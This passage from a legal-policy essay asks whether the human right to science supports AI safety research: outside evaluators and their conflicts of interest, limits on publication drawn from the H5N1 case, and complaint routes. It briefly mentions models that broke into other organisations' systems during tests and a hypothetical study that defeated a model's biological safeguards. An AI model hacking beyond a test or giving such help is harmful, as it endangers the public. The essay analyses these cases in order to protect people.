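
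Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may choose their auditors before it is settled exactly what the auditors will have to check.

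A promise of this kind still differs from a duty in who can complain when a company breaks it. The administration can put pressure on a company that ignores the Accord, and METR may have rights under its contract with Anthropic, but Marta and the nurse in Lima are not parties to either. A due diligence law could let a regulator act on their behalf, and in paragraph 84 the Committee also wants victims to have access to courts. The argument from danger goes further morally, because under it the developer owes an answer to the people at risk. But it is only a moral claim unless a legislature or court adopts it.

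A developer can also withdraw a promise more easily. Gyges argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic compares its programme to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is fair about what METR can see but misleading about its power, because a bank cannot remove its examiners when it dislikes their report. If Anthropic had a duty to let someone independent assess a dangerous model, it could still end its agreement with METR, but it would then have to find a suitable replacement.

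Giving evaluators access also does not by itself oblige a developer to change anything. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Under the Guiding Principles, a company must act on what its due diligence reveals and track whether the action worked. An evaluator who found that a model could deceive its users would therefore have grounds to ask why the company had released it anyway.

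Promises have the advantage that they can go further than the law. Amodei's offer exceeded any duty a legislature was likely to impose in September 2026, and a company facing a legal minimum may do no more than it requires. A law could reduce this risk by setting a minimum for everyone and leaving developers free to offer more. That would also protect a generous developer from competitors that save time and money by admitting no outsiders.

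### Evaluators chosen by the developer

In all five of these arrangements the developer chose the evaluator, which is a weakness. The Committee's remedy for conflicts of interest, in paragraph 59, is to disclose them. Disclosure is a good start for AI evaluations, but it doesn't remove the conflict.

Financial conflicts of interest are the easiest to recognise. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, some of whom decline, and says that payment never depends on the results. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide equipment and workspace. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. A company that might still be for sale has a reason to stay on good terms with a rich buyer, although the refusal could also be taken as evidence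 of independence. OpenAI's programme includes rules on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods, which could help if they stopped evaluators from moving straight into jobs at the company they had assessed.

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for access. Transluce hopes to return to OpenAI in 2027 for a fuller study, and its reputation will partly rest on that work. Even without a threat, it could see that a harsh report might make that study less likely. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team. Screening for security and conflicts of interest is reasonable, but it gives the company some influence over who evaluates it.

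**Personal ties** are harder to regulate. Gyges points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them, and argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if held to the legal standard of independence for accountants. The comparison is useful, but few people know enough about advanced models to evaluate them, and many of those have worked with, or at least know, the people who build them. A rule that excluded them all would leave mainly assessors who could not tell a good test from a bad one. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a related view from Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

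METR publicly criticised the staff survey behind one of Anthropic's risk assessments while it depended on Anthropic for information. This gives some reason for confidence because it shows that an evaluator with close ties to a developer can be critical, but it does not show what METR would do if criticism meant losing access.

Having several evaluators helps, because a lenient one would risk embarrassment if another were stricter. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture. Whether Accenture would meet the open letter's condition on independence depends on what other business it does with Anthropic.

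A more complete solution would take the choice of evaluator away from the developer. A public body could keep a list of qualified evaluators, assign them to companies, and pay them from a fee charged to all developers. Evaluators would have less reason to please the company they were assessing, although they might want to please the public body instead. This idea goes further than paragraph 59 but follows from the Committee's concern that research should not serve the interests of whoever pays for it.

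The signatories of the open letter want embedded evaluations to supplement wider access for independent researchers, not replace it. At present, a developer can ignore Marta, a Spanish academic who has criticised its product. A public body with open criteria would at least have to consider her application and give her a reason if it turned her down.

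## Limits on research and publication for security reasons

Suppose a public body did admit Marta to a developer's offices, and she found a reliable way to make its model help with an attack. Publishing every detail could endanger people, but suppressing the finding could leave them relying on a model that nobody outside the company knew to be unsafe. The argument's fourth premise is that security concerns do not defeat the duties to enable AI safety research. Defending this premise requires a workable way to distinguish justified restrictions from those that use security as an excuse.

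### Article 4, one condition at a time

Any limit on the right to science must meet the conditions in Article 4 of the Covenant. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights applies these conditions to science in paragraphs 21 and 22 of General Comment 25.

The limit must first have a basis in law. *Look before you leap* (Donders and Plozza, 2023) explains that unwritten law can count, but people must be able to find the rule and foresee how officials will apply it. The *Limburg Principles*, which a group of experts drew up in 1986 to interpret the Covenant, add that the law must be general, already be in force, and provide remedies against abuse. If a minister telephoned Marta's university and told it to hold back her paper, the order would fail this condition even if the minister had good reasons.

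The limit must also serve only "the general welfare in a democratic society". Article 4 does not include national security. Donders and Plozza report that the drafters deliberately left it out, along with public order and morals, because they did not consider such aims relevant to economic and social rights. For example, a government should not be able to deny people food for the sake of public order.

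The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights does not list national security as a ground for limiting the right to science, but a state can still justify some security restrictions as promoting the general welfare. The *Limburg Principles* define general welfare as the well-being of the people as a whole. This surely includes protection from pandemics, but it is much less clear that it includes keeping a national lead in AI. Donders and Plozza go further and would accept national security itself as a legitimate aim. They point out that some of the states negotiating Article 15(3) wanted it to protect only the freedom "indispensable" for research, so that governments could still impose security limits. A state that restricts a paper may also have to comply with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which expressly allows limits on free expression for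 national security.

Next, the limit must be compatible with the nature of the right. The Committee takes this to mean that it must leave the core obligations intact. This test is partly circular, because one core obligation is to remove any limit on research that Article 4 does not allow. The version in the *Limburg Principles*, under which a limit may not jeopardise the essence of the right, is easier to apply. A ban on publishing anything about how AI models fail would jeopardise that essence, but a ban on publishing a few dangerous prompts would not.

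Proportionality will probably decide most disputes. The state must choose the least restrictive measure that would be effective. If delaying publication for three months would protect nobody, a researcher cannot defeat a longer delay by arguing that three months would restrict her less.

How much a state has to prove depends on what it restricts. In paragraph 22, the Committee accepts limits on applications of science to keep products safe, and limits on the research process, particularly to protect people who take part in experiments. It imposes a strict burden of justification for any limit on the content of research. Spain would be limiting Marta's process if it required her to run risky tests on a computer with no internet connection. It would need much better evidence to forbid her to ask whether a model could help a poisoner, or to report the answer, because that would limit the content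 of her research.

### Precaution in research and in products

In paragraph 56, the Committee describes the harms that call for action under the precautionary principle, even before the science is certain. They include threats to human life or health, serious and effectively irreversible damage, and harm that is unfair to present or future generations. In paragraph 57, the Committee acknowledges that applying the principle to research itself is controversial, because a state can limit research only under Article 4. The Committee applies the principle more broadly to the use of scientific results.

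The difference also makes practical sense, because research is how people find out whether a danger is real. If uncertainty were enough to stop the research, nobody could resolve it and the ban might never end. A developer that postpones releasing a model that may be unsafe while others test it may lose money, but the tests can show whether the concern was justified.

In AI, research is harder to separate from its uses. In the incidents of summer 2026, models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, so the harm came from the research itself. A reader could also use a method for defeating a model's safeguards on the day it is published. A reasonable approach is to apply precaution to how researchers contain a dangerous experiment rather than to the question they are asking.

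Donders and Plozza suggest sharing the burden of proof. The state would have to show that a limit is necessary and proportionate, while those who want to use a technology would have to show that its possible harms are acceptable. This is fair to a developer that wants to sell a model, but applying it to Marta's paper would be unfair to her, because nobody can prove that a publication will never help an attacker.

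### The duty to prevent harm

The right to science may sometimes require restrictions as well as permit them. Donders and Plozza infer from the word "benefits" in Article 15 that people also have a right to protection from harmful science. If a state knows or ought to know of a serious danger, it may have to limit research or its applications. This is a lot to infer from one word, but a state's duty to protect life can lead to the same result.

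International lawyers define this duty using three related ideas. Prevention applies when the danger is scientifically established, and precaution applies when serious and irreversible harm is probable but still uncertain. Due diligence is the standard of effort the state has to meet in either case. Besson explains that a state fails to meet this standard if it knew or should have known about the risk and could have acted. The state does not have to guarantee that no harm occurs, and human rights law usually requires diligence only about real and immediate risks.

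In a 2011 opinion on seabed mining, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea treated precaution as an integral part of due diligence. Donders and Plozza use this and similar cases to argue that a state must not ignore a plausible danger just because the science is unsettled. Its response should depend on how large and how likely the harm is, and whether it could be reversed.

A state is responsible for what it should have known, so it cannot avoid responsibility by preventing research into the risks. A government that suppressed tests of AI models would weaken its own ability to foresee the harm it has a duty to prevent. That duty therefore supports AI safety research as well as some restrictions on it.

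Besson places the duty to protect against dangerous science inside the right to science itself and says that the harm in question is primarily harm to science. Lawyers usually treat this protection as an outside limit that other rights, such as life and health, impose on the right to science. On Besson's view, a dispute over a dangerous paper is a conflict between two parts of the same right.

Besson also objects to settling such conflicts by weighing total harms against total benefits, because human rights are supposed to protect individuals from that kind of calculation. Besson worries, too, that asking for scientific certainty about a risk encourages more research into the risky technology, which helps to lock in its use. For example, an AI developer could cite its safety research programme as a reason to keep selling a model whose safety is in doubt.

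Besson would give the public a larger part in these decisions, and mentions citizens' juries on genome editing in Britain and Australia, and Swiss votes on research bans. Such a jury could sensibly decide which experiments on AI and biology a country should allow. It would be less suited to deciding whether to release a particular dangerous file, because the jurors would have to read it. Besson's criticism also does not remove the need to compare harms. Article 4, as the Committee reads it, requires a comparison of burdens and benefits, though not everything has to be reduced to numbers.

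### The bird flu dispute

The dispute over bird flu research in 2011 and 2012 is an example of a government trying to control a scientific paper for security reasons. The H5N1 virus had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but people caught it from birds, not from one another. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets have airways similar to ours, so the new virus could presumably have caused a human pandemic. The US National Institutes of Health had funded the work to learn how the virus might evolve.

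Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, describes the review of a paper that Fouchier's team prepared for the American journal *Science*. The National Institutes of Health referred the paper to a biosecurity advisory board, which unanimously recommended against publication unless the team removed some details of its methods. In February 2012, a meeting organised by the World Health Organization recommended publishing the paper in full because the results would help health authorities monitor the virus. The advisory board considered a revised version the following month and supported publication, although a third of its members remained opposed.

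The American board could only give advice, but the Dutch government had a legal power to control exports, though it was not designed for scientific papers. EU Regulation 428/2009 required a licence to export certain "dual-use" items, which have both civil and military uses. These included technology related to H5 bird flu viruses, and sending information electronically to a country outside the EU counted as an export. In April 2012 the government announced that Fouchier needed a licence to send his paper to *Science*.

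If Fouchier had sent his H5N1 paper without an export licence, he could have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He was defiant at first but then applied for the licence. CIDRAP News' *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) reported on 27 April that the government had granted it, and *Science* published the paper.

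The regulation did not cover basic scientific research, and Fouchier said his work was basic. At other times he had described it as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines. The medical centre went to court to challenge the licence requirement, and a district court ruled for the government in September 2013. According to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, the ruling meant that similar Dutch studies would need a licence. But in July 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling. It held that there had been no case to decide, because the medical centre had asked for a licence and received one. This left open whether the research was basic and whether the government had been entitled to demand a licence.

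The dispute is therefore a weak precedent for any argument about the right to science. Under Article 4, the Dutch restriction was based on a published law, but no European government had ever applied that law to a manuscript, so Fouchier could hardly have foreseen its use. Preventing a pandemic is clearly a legitimate aim, and the licence delayed the paper by only a few weeks. But the government threatened Fouchier with prison although, as the biosecurity researcher Koos van der Bruggen told Arms Control Law, nobody had accused him of breaking any rules on his research.

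The advisory board's change of mind suggests that restrictions of this kind should expire unless renewed, because expert opinion about a danger can shift within months. Another weakness, according to Enemark, is that the Dutch government could only refuse the licence or let the whole world read the paper. He proposes a licence for "targeted export", which would let scientists send their findings to selected recipients, possibly including public health laboratories. He acknowledges that this would probably help a scientist's career less than publication would.

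Somebody would still have to select the recipients. Van der Bruggen and others had advised the Dutch government to create a permanent commission that could help scientists judge such risks. The government declined in October 2014 because it thought its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen objected that both offices were part of the government and so not independent.

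### Research security and its limits

Governments also restrict research because a rival state might steal or exploit it. *A Duty to Protect from Science?* argues that such "research security" measures, such as vetting researchers and licensing exports, are consistent with the right to science. On its account, a state has a duty to anticipate the harm that science could do to its people, and these measures are one way to fulfil that duty. The state must then restrict research no more than that purpose requires. In the paper's example, no reasonable reading of international law would have obliged the United States to share its nuclear technology with the Soviet Union.

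Some of this is convincing. A law against stealing trade secrets, for example, barely restricts honest researchers. The paper acknowledges that some measures have gone wrong. It criticises the China Initiative, an American programme under which, it says, the authorities subjected Chinese academics to arbitrary surveillance and malicious prosecutions. It also cites a Canadian policy that withholds funding from institutions whose research partnerships break government security rules. That policy lacks the force of law, so it may fail the first condition of Article 4.

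A much weaker part of the argument is that a state owes the right to science only to its own people and may restrict foreigners' access to protect its economy. The *Limburg Principles* state that, as a general rule, the Covenant applies equally to nationals and non-nationals. The exception for developing countries covers only economic rights, and the experts read it narrowly. A Peruvian doctoral student in Madrid therefore has the same research freedom as a Spanish one. Spain owes less to a student in Lima, though the Committee still expects it to justify under Article 4 any obstacles to international collaboration.

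Protecting domestic companies is also hard to describe as "solely" for the general welfare. The paper relies partly on the security exceptions in trade treaties, but those excuse a state from its trade obligations, not from its human rights obligations. Under the *Limburg Principles*, states have no general or residual power to limit Covenant rights. The legal scholar Lea Shaver, whose view the paper rejects, argues that the right to science originally emphasized access and that any protection for innovation must be compatible with access.

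### Computing, model weights and software flaws

Similar export controls could affect AI safety research. In 2021 the EU replaced the regulation in Fouchier's case, but the new regulation still controls technology as well as goods and still exempts basic research. Most papers on AI safety would fall outside it. The exception might be a paper that reproduced a model's instructions for making a listed virus. Such a paper would be a study of the model, not the virus, but readers could still use the instructions.

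Controls on hardware restrict research less directly. The United States limits exports of the most advanced AI chips, and the Netherlands requires export licences for some of the machines that make them. A laboratory that cannot get enough chips cannot repeat large experiments on a model's internal workings. The Netherlands has ratified the Covenant, whose core obligations, according to General Comment 25, include not restricting the movement of goods and knowledge between scientists more than Article 4 allows.

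Even so, a researcher would struggle to show that the Dutch government violated this obligation by refusing a licence for a chip-making machine, because the machine is so remote from any one experiment. A restriction on renting computing time to foreign universities would be easier to challenge, because the supplier can monitor how a customer uses rented computers and cut off access. A state could therefore admit civilian researchers while keeping out a foreign army.

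Model weights are more like Fouchier's virus than his paper, because anyone who copies them has the working system. A law requiring developers to guard their weights against theft would serve the general welfare and hinder researchers little, if they could still study the model on the developer's premises or through a secure connection. Fear of theft is a poor reason to refuse every kind of access, since interviews and test reports do not expose the weights.

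A ban on publishing weights would hinder researchers more, because they can study a model with published weights without anyone's permission. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced models, but it exempted published weights. The government announced in May, before companies had to comply, that it was dropping the rule. A state might still reasonably require developers to test a powerful model before they publish its weights, since nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Such a requirement would limit the release of a product rather than the content of a study, so the precautionary principle would apply more readily.

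For ordinary software flaws, the usual delay between reporting and publishing is a good compromise, because users can install a fix before most attackers learn of the flaw. A law that required a short delay for this purpose would probably pass the Article 4 test. It would be harder for the state to justify making researchers report flaws to the government and then keeping those flaws secret. Intelligence agencies sometimes keep flaws secret so that they can use them, which leaves everyone who runs the software exposed.

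### A company's own restriction

Anthropic applied similar reasoning to a whole model in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public but gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their own software. Article 4 governs limits that states impose, so it does not apply to this decision. If a state bound by the Covenant had ordered Anthropic to withhold the model, the order would have had to have a basis in law and meet Article 4's other conditions.

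Such a state would have to judge Anthropic's own choice under its duty to protect the right to science from interference by others. Withholding a dangerous model is not normally interference. The state's duty to prevent harm might even have required it to order the model withheld if the company had not done so itself. But a developer could also use a security restriction to avoid critics, by giving the model only to organisations unlikely to embarrass it, or exaggerate the danger to make the model sound more impressive.

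Outside testing is the best protection against this. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos, so the public did not have to rely entirely on Anthropic's account. A state could require a developer that withholds a model on security grounds to allow such testing and to explain how it chooses who gets access.

The restriction also blocked research that had little to do with hacking. A psychologist outside the selected group could not study whether Mythos flattered its users. Supervised access for a few such researchers would have added some risk, but much less than a public release. A state could reasonably ask a company to consider such access, although it would be hard to show that the Covenant required it.

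### A study that finds dangerous biological help

In a hypothetical case, Marta and two biologists at her university test whether an American company's model would help someone cause a disease outbreak. They hold 200 conversations with it, and in 12 of them it gives advice that both biologists consider dangerous. Their draft paper reports that the safeguards fail, quotes the prompts that defeated them, and reproduces the model's answers. Spain is considering five measures.

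| Measure | Risk reduced | Knowledge lost | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | A great deal, though attackers may find the weakness themselves | The whole study, including the warning to users | The government |
| Licence | As much as a ban if officials refuse, and less if they approve the paper with conditions | Anything from a few weeks to the whole study | An export control office, with an appeal to a court |
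| 90-day delay | A great deal for the prompts if the developer repairs the model, but little for the answers | Three months in which others could have used the findings | The law sets the period |
| Redaction | A great deal, if the authors remove both the prompts and the answers | Readers' ability to repeat the test exactly and check the biologists' judgement | The authors, with an independent reviewer if the state disagrees |
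| Access for vetted researchers | Almost as much as a ban, if the full study goes only to them and nobody leaks it | Little for the researchers admitted, but a great deal for everyone else | An independent body |

Preventing an outbreak clearly serves the general welfare, so a ban would meet that condition. It would also need a basis in existing Spanish law. But it would almost certainly fail on proportionality, because Spain could withhold the dangerous parts and let Marta publish the rest. A ban would also leave the model's other users unaware that its safeguards fail and reduce the pressure on the developer to fix them.

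Marta might need an export licence anyway. If the answers contained specific instructions for producing a virus on the EU's list, sending them to an American journal could count as an export, as Fouchier's paper did. On a strict reading, sending them to the American developer as a warning could also count, even though the developer's own model wrote them. Spain would need a fast procedure for such warnings. If Spain required a licence for every paper on AI and biology, it would delay harmless studies too and would struggle to meet the strict burden in paragraph 22.

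The 90-day delay makes sense for the prompts because the developer can use them to improve its safeguards, after which they are much less useful to an attacker. But the answers would be just as dangerous after 90 days, because a software update does not change the biology in them. The delay would also do little good if the developer had published the model's weights, because people could keep running the old version.

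Marta can permanently leave out the answers without losing her main finding, because her paper is about the model, not viruses. She can still report how many answers were dangerous and how the biologists scored them. But readers would have to trust those scores, and the developer might say the advice was wrong or that anyone could find it in a textbook.

Access for vetted researchers would help settle that dispute. A few outside specialists could read the complete answers under secure conditions and publish their own judgement of how dangerous the answers are. This arrangement would resemble Enemark's targeted export licence. The group should be small, since every extra copy could leak, and the developer should not choose the members.

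The most proportionate response is therefore for Marta to warn the developer at once, publish her main finding, hold back the prompts for 90 days, and show the answers only to the vetted specialists. Even the main finding carries some risk, because an attacker could learn from it which model to try. She could withhold the model's name while the developer repairs the model. If the developer refused to repair it, users would have a stronger claim to know which model was unsafe.

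If the specialists found that the answers contained nothing beyond a standard textbook, Spain would have little reason to restrict them. If the weights were already public, there might never be a safe date to publish the prompts, and Spain could justify barring their publication for much longer. It should then make sure that health officials and suppliers of biological materials received a full warning.

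### When security becomes an excuse

Xanthaki warns that governments have used emergencies, "real or inflated", to avoid democratic control over how they use science. The *Limburg Principles* say that national security cannot be a pretext for vague or arbitrary limits on trade union rights, and the same rule makes equal sense for science. An official who wants to protect a national AI company can call an embarrassing paper dangerous, and the public cannot check the claim without reading the paper. Developers can misuse the same argument when they refuse access or demand redactions.

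But some disclosures cannot be undone. If Spain wrongly delays Marta's paper, she can still publish it three months later, but no court can take back a usable method for causing an outbreak once Spain has wrongly let her publish it. This is a good reason to be more cautious about irreversible harm, as Donders and Plozza recommend.

But secrecy can also do irreversible harm. A patient may die because nobody warned the hospital about a faulty model, and officials can keep renewing a temporary restriction. The argument from irreversibility is therefore a much stronger reason to withhold specific details that an attacker could use than to hide the existence of a danger, because people need to know about a danger to protect themselves.

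A state can make abuse harder by setting an end date for each restriction and publishing how many it has imposed. It also needs a reviewer who can read the full paper and overrule the official who restricted it. The reviewer could be a judge with expert advisers, or a commission like the one the Dutch government rejected. Independent experts will be hard to find, since many people who can judge such a paper work for governments or developers. But the state can at least give Marta its full reasons and let her answer them, because she already knows what is in her paper.

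## How the right can be enforced

If Spain suppressed Marta's paper without good reason, or failed to protect her from a developer, she would need somewhere to complain. The argument's fifth premise is that such a place exists. In paragraph 89 of General Comment 25, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights calls the right to science "enforceable" and therefore "justiciable", meaning a court or similar body can rule on it. The Committee tells states to provide effective remedies, even when the violation is a failure to act. But it cannot create those remedies itself, and the ones available to a researcher depend on where she lives and the nature of her complaint.

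### Who has accepted the treaty and its complaints procedure

A person can complain to the Committee only about a state that has joined the Covenant's Optional Protocol, a separate 2008 treaty. In February 2026 the Covenant had 173 parties and the Protocol had 31, according to UN Geneva's *Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights Holds Annual Meeting with States* (2026). *Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, lists Spain, France, Germany and Italy among the Protocol's parties.

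Britain, China, Canada and Peru have accepted the Covenant without the Protocol. The nurse in Lima therefore has the right to science but cannot take a complaint about it to the Committee. In 2025 the Committee encouraged Britain to join the Protocol (Equality and Human Rights Commission, *ICESCR concluding observations 2025, paragraph 64*), but Britain has not done so.

The United States has signed but not ratified the Covenant, so it does not report to the Committee, nobody can bring a complaint against it there, and American judges cannot apply the Covenant as law.

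Ratification might change less than researchers hope. When the United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, it declared that the treaty's main provisions would not take effect in American courts without further legislation. The Senate would probably insist on the same condition for the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. The government would then report to the Committee every five years, but American researchers still could not sue under that Covenant.

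### The steps of a complaint

1. **Jurisdiction.** The complaint must be against a state that has joined the Protocol, and the person complaining must be under that state's jurisdiction. The events must have happened after the Protocol took effect there, or have continued after that date. Nobody can use the procedure against a company.
2. **Victim status.** The person must be an actual or potential victim. The Committee does not review a law in the abstract, however bad it may be.
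3. **Domestic remedies.** The person must first try the remedies available at home, unless these take unreasonably long. The complaint must normally reach the Committee within a year of the final domestic decision.
4. **The merits.** The Committee asks whether the state took reasonable steps, bearing in mind that several different policies may be reasonable.
5. **The Committee's views.** If the Committee finds a violation, it recommends how the state should put things right. The state must consider these "views" and reply within six months, but they are not legally binding.

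Boggio and Romano's *Freedom of research and the right to science* notes that going through the domestic courts alone can take years or even decades. While a complaint is pending, the Committee can ask a state to prevent irreparable harm, which would matter if a developer were about to delete the model in dispute.

By February 2026 the Committee had received almost 400 complaints. It had closed 236, and another 182 were still pending. Among the closed cases, it found a violation in 22 and no violation in three. It discontinued 180, and the other 31 decisions concerned admissibility. People usually win when the Committee decides the merits of their complaint, but it has done so in only about one closed case in ten.

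The Protocol also allows the Committee to investigate grave or systematic violations, and such an investigation does not require an individual victim. But states have to accept this procedure separately, and Verdragenbank lists only five that have: Belgium, El Salvador, Finland, Portugal and San Marino.

### S.C. and G.P. v. Italy

The Committee considered a claim about scientific research in *S.C. and G.P. v. Italy* (*Views adopted by the Committee under the Optional Protocol*, 2019). S.C. carried a hereditary bone disorder. In 2009 she and her partner produced ten embryos through fertility treatment at a private clinic in Italy. Only one was known to be free of the disorder, and it had a low chance of implanting.

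S.C. did not want the clinic to transfer this embryo to her uterus. The clinic said Italian law did not let her withdraw her consent after fertilisation, and threatened to sue. She gave in and later miscarried. The couple then asked for the other nine embryos so they could donate them to research, and the clinic refused because the law banned research on embryos.

The couple sued the clinic and the Italian state in 2012. The case reached Italy's Constitutional Court, which declined in 2016 to rule on the research ban. It saw a conflict between the right to enjoy the benefits of science and the rights of the embryo, and said that parliament should settle it. The couple complained to the Committee on 20 March 2017, two days before a year had passed. In March 2019 the Committee found that the forced transfer had violated S.C.'s right to health. It rejected the science claim as inadmissible,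 for three reasons:

- **Benefits of science.** The couple argued that the ban slowed the search for a cure. The Committee would have considered this if they had shown a probable, or at least reasonable, link between donating these particular embryos and a treatment that would help them. They had not shown that anyone would even use the embryos to study the disorder.
- **Participation in science.** The Committee did not decide whether the Covenant includes a right to take part in research. Even if it does, the couple had not shown that giving embryos to other people's research counts as taking part.
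- **Freedom of research.** The couple had never said they intended to do any research themselves, so they could not be victims of a limit on it.

The decision shows who can use the procedure, though it did not settle what the right to science covers. A year later, in General Comment 25, the Committee declared a right to participate in science, but it must apply the victim requirement whatever the right covers. This makes tiny individual stakes a legal difficulty as well as a philosophical one. In the earlier example, Ana's yearly risk of grave harm from AI fell by one in a million. Her complaint would fail because she could not show that a particular study of a particular model would probably benefit her.

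### If Marta complained

Suppose Marta asks an American developer to let her study a model's internal workings, the developer refuses, and no Spanish law helps her. Spain has joined the Protocol and she lives there, so she could complain about Spain's failure to act. Timing would not be a problem, because a developer that still has the model is in a similar position to the clinic in the Italian case. The Committee treated that clinic's refusal as continuing because the clinic still had the embryos and could hand them over at any time.

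Marta would also have a stronger claim to be a victim than the Italian couple, because she intends to do the research herself. She should have a written research plan that explains why she needs this model and why an ordinary account is not enough, because a general complaint that AI companies are too secretive would fail.

She would then have to try the legal remedies available in Spain. Depending on the records she wanted, these might include an application to a regulator, a lawsuit, and an appeal to the Constitutional Court. By the time she finished, the developer might have withdrawn the model. She could ask the Committee to make an interim request that Spain have a copy preserved, but Spain might have no legal power to make an American company keep one.

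Marta's greatest difficulty would be the merits. The Italian clinic refused because a law forbade the research, so its refusal could be traced to the state. No Spanish law forbids the developer to help Marta, so she would have to show that Spain was obliged to make the company help. Spain could answer that it relied on EU rules and public inspectors instead, and the Committee would probably accept this as one of several reasonable policies.

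Her chances would be much better if a Spanish court had ordered her to pay damages for publishing her results, because Spain would then have to justify the order under Article 4.

Even if Marta won, the Committee would address its views to Spain, not the developer. Spain might take them more seriously than some states would. In 2018 its Supreme Court treated the views of the UN committee on discrimination against women as binding and awarded €600,000 to a mother whose former husband had killed their daughter. But compensating one person is much easier than changing the law on access to AI models, which a court might leave to parliament.

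### Reports, reviews and letters

Most of the Committee's work is examining states' reports, a process that covers all 173 parties. Campaign groups can submit "shadow reports" that contradict a government's account. If a Spanish group reported that companies were banning AI safety researchers, the Committee could question Spain about it in public and recommend a law. The group would not need to find a victim or spend years in court.

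The Committee has paid science little attention in these reviews. In 2018 its chair, Maria Virginia Bras Gomes, said it had not consistently dwelt on Article 15 in its dialogues with states (UN Geneva, 2018). It may now be more receptive to questions about AI, since it held "an initial reflection" on AI and Covenant rights in February 2026 (UN Geneva, 2026).

The Committee has very little time. It lost more than 30% of its meeting time in 2025 because of a UN funding crisis. By February 2026, 49 state reports were overdue and about 40 more were awaiting review. After each review, the Committee selects three urgent recommendations for the state to carry out within 24 months, but 18 states were late in reporting on theirs. A recommendation on AI safety research would have to compete for one of those three places with matters such as housing and hunger.

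The Universal Periodic Review, in which UN member states examine one another's human rights records, covers every member regardless of which treaties it has ratified. It therefore includes the United States, but the American government did not attend its scheduled review in November 2025.

A researcher can also write to the UN special rapporteur on cultural rights, the post that Shaheed and later Xanthaki held. Special rapporteurs can take up individual cases with governments, and they sometimes write to companies. The researcher does not have to go to court first. A letter from the rapporteur could embarrass a developer that had banned a critic, and it might arrive while the model was still available. But neither the developer nor the government would have to comply.

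The inter-American human rights system offers another way to invoke the right to science against the United States. Boggio and Romano suggest bringing claims about science to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights under the American Declaration of 1948, which includes a right to share in the benefits of scientific discoveries. The Commission accepts petitions against the United States under this declaration, but its decisions are not binding, and the American government does not regard the declaration as binding either.

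### National constitutions and the EU Charter

A national court, unlike the Committee, can issue an order that the parties must obey. Spain's constitution protects scientific production and creation, and it requires courts to interpret fundamental rights in line with the human rights treaties Spain has ratified. Marta could therefore cite General Comment 25 in a Spanish court to support a claim based on a constitutional right, without asking the judge to enforce the comment itself. Mexico's constitution goes further and has included a right to enjoy the benefits of science since 2019.

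Germany's constitution guarantees freedom of research. In 1973 its Constitutional Court held that the state must therefore not interfere with research and must also provide the staff, money and organisation that free science needs. This second duty is close to Besson's idea of a right to scientific institutions. The court's rulings bind the government, but this one still lets the government decide which research to fund.

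German courts also take constitutional rights into account in disputes between private parties. In 2021 the Federal Court of Justice weighed users' freedom of expression against Facebook's freedom to run its business. It struck down terms that let the company suspend accounts without first telling users, giving reasons and letting them respond. A German researcher banned from a chatbot could ask for the same treatment. The developer could fairly reply that a chatbot, unlike a social network, is mostly not a place for public discussion, but the researcher could rely on freedom of research instead of freedom of expression.

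Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights says that scientific research shall be "free of constraint". The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they carry out EU law. Individuals can bring claims directly to the EU's Court of Justice only about violations by EU bodies. Boggio and Romano write that the Court can hear only such claims, but national courts can also refer questions to it, and the European Commission can sue a member state. In 2020, in a case brought by the Commission, the Court held that a Hungarian law on foreign universities had violated Article 13. By then, the law had already forced the Central European University to move most of its teaching from Budapest to Vienna.

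For Marta, Article 13 would be most useful alongside a specific EU law. If a regulator refused her application for platform data under the Digital Services Act, it would be applying EU law and would have to respect the Charter. She could then argue that the regulator had given her research too little weight. Without such a law, Article 13's phrase "free of constraint" supports a claim against interference much better than a claim to a company's files.

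### Whether another right would serve her better

The European Convention on Human Rights does not mention science, but the European Court of Human Rights can make binding rulings under it against 46 states. Researchers have tried to bring science under the Convention through other rights. In *Parrillo v. Italy* (2015), another case about donating embryos to research, the applicant argued that research was a fundamental aspect of freedom of expression. The Court treated the case mainly as one about private life and found no violation, so the ruling did little to clarify researchers' freedom.

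The Court has been more helpful on access to information. In *Magyar Helsinki Bizottság v. Hungary* (2016), a human rights group was studying the quality of court-appointed lawyers, and two police departments refused to name the lawyers they had used. The Court held that freedom of expression can include a right to information held by the state. It asks whether the applicant needs the information to inform the public, whether the information is of public interest, whether the applicant acts as a public watchdog, and whether the information already exists. It expressly said that academic researchers may qualify.

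That ruling might help a researcher who wanted test results from Britain's AI Security Institute, since Britain is a party to the Convention and the institute is a public body. However, the institute could still withhold details for security reasons, and the ruling does not give anyone a right to a private company's records.

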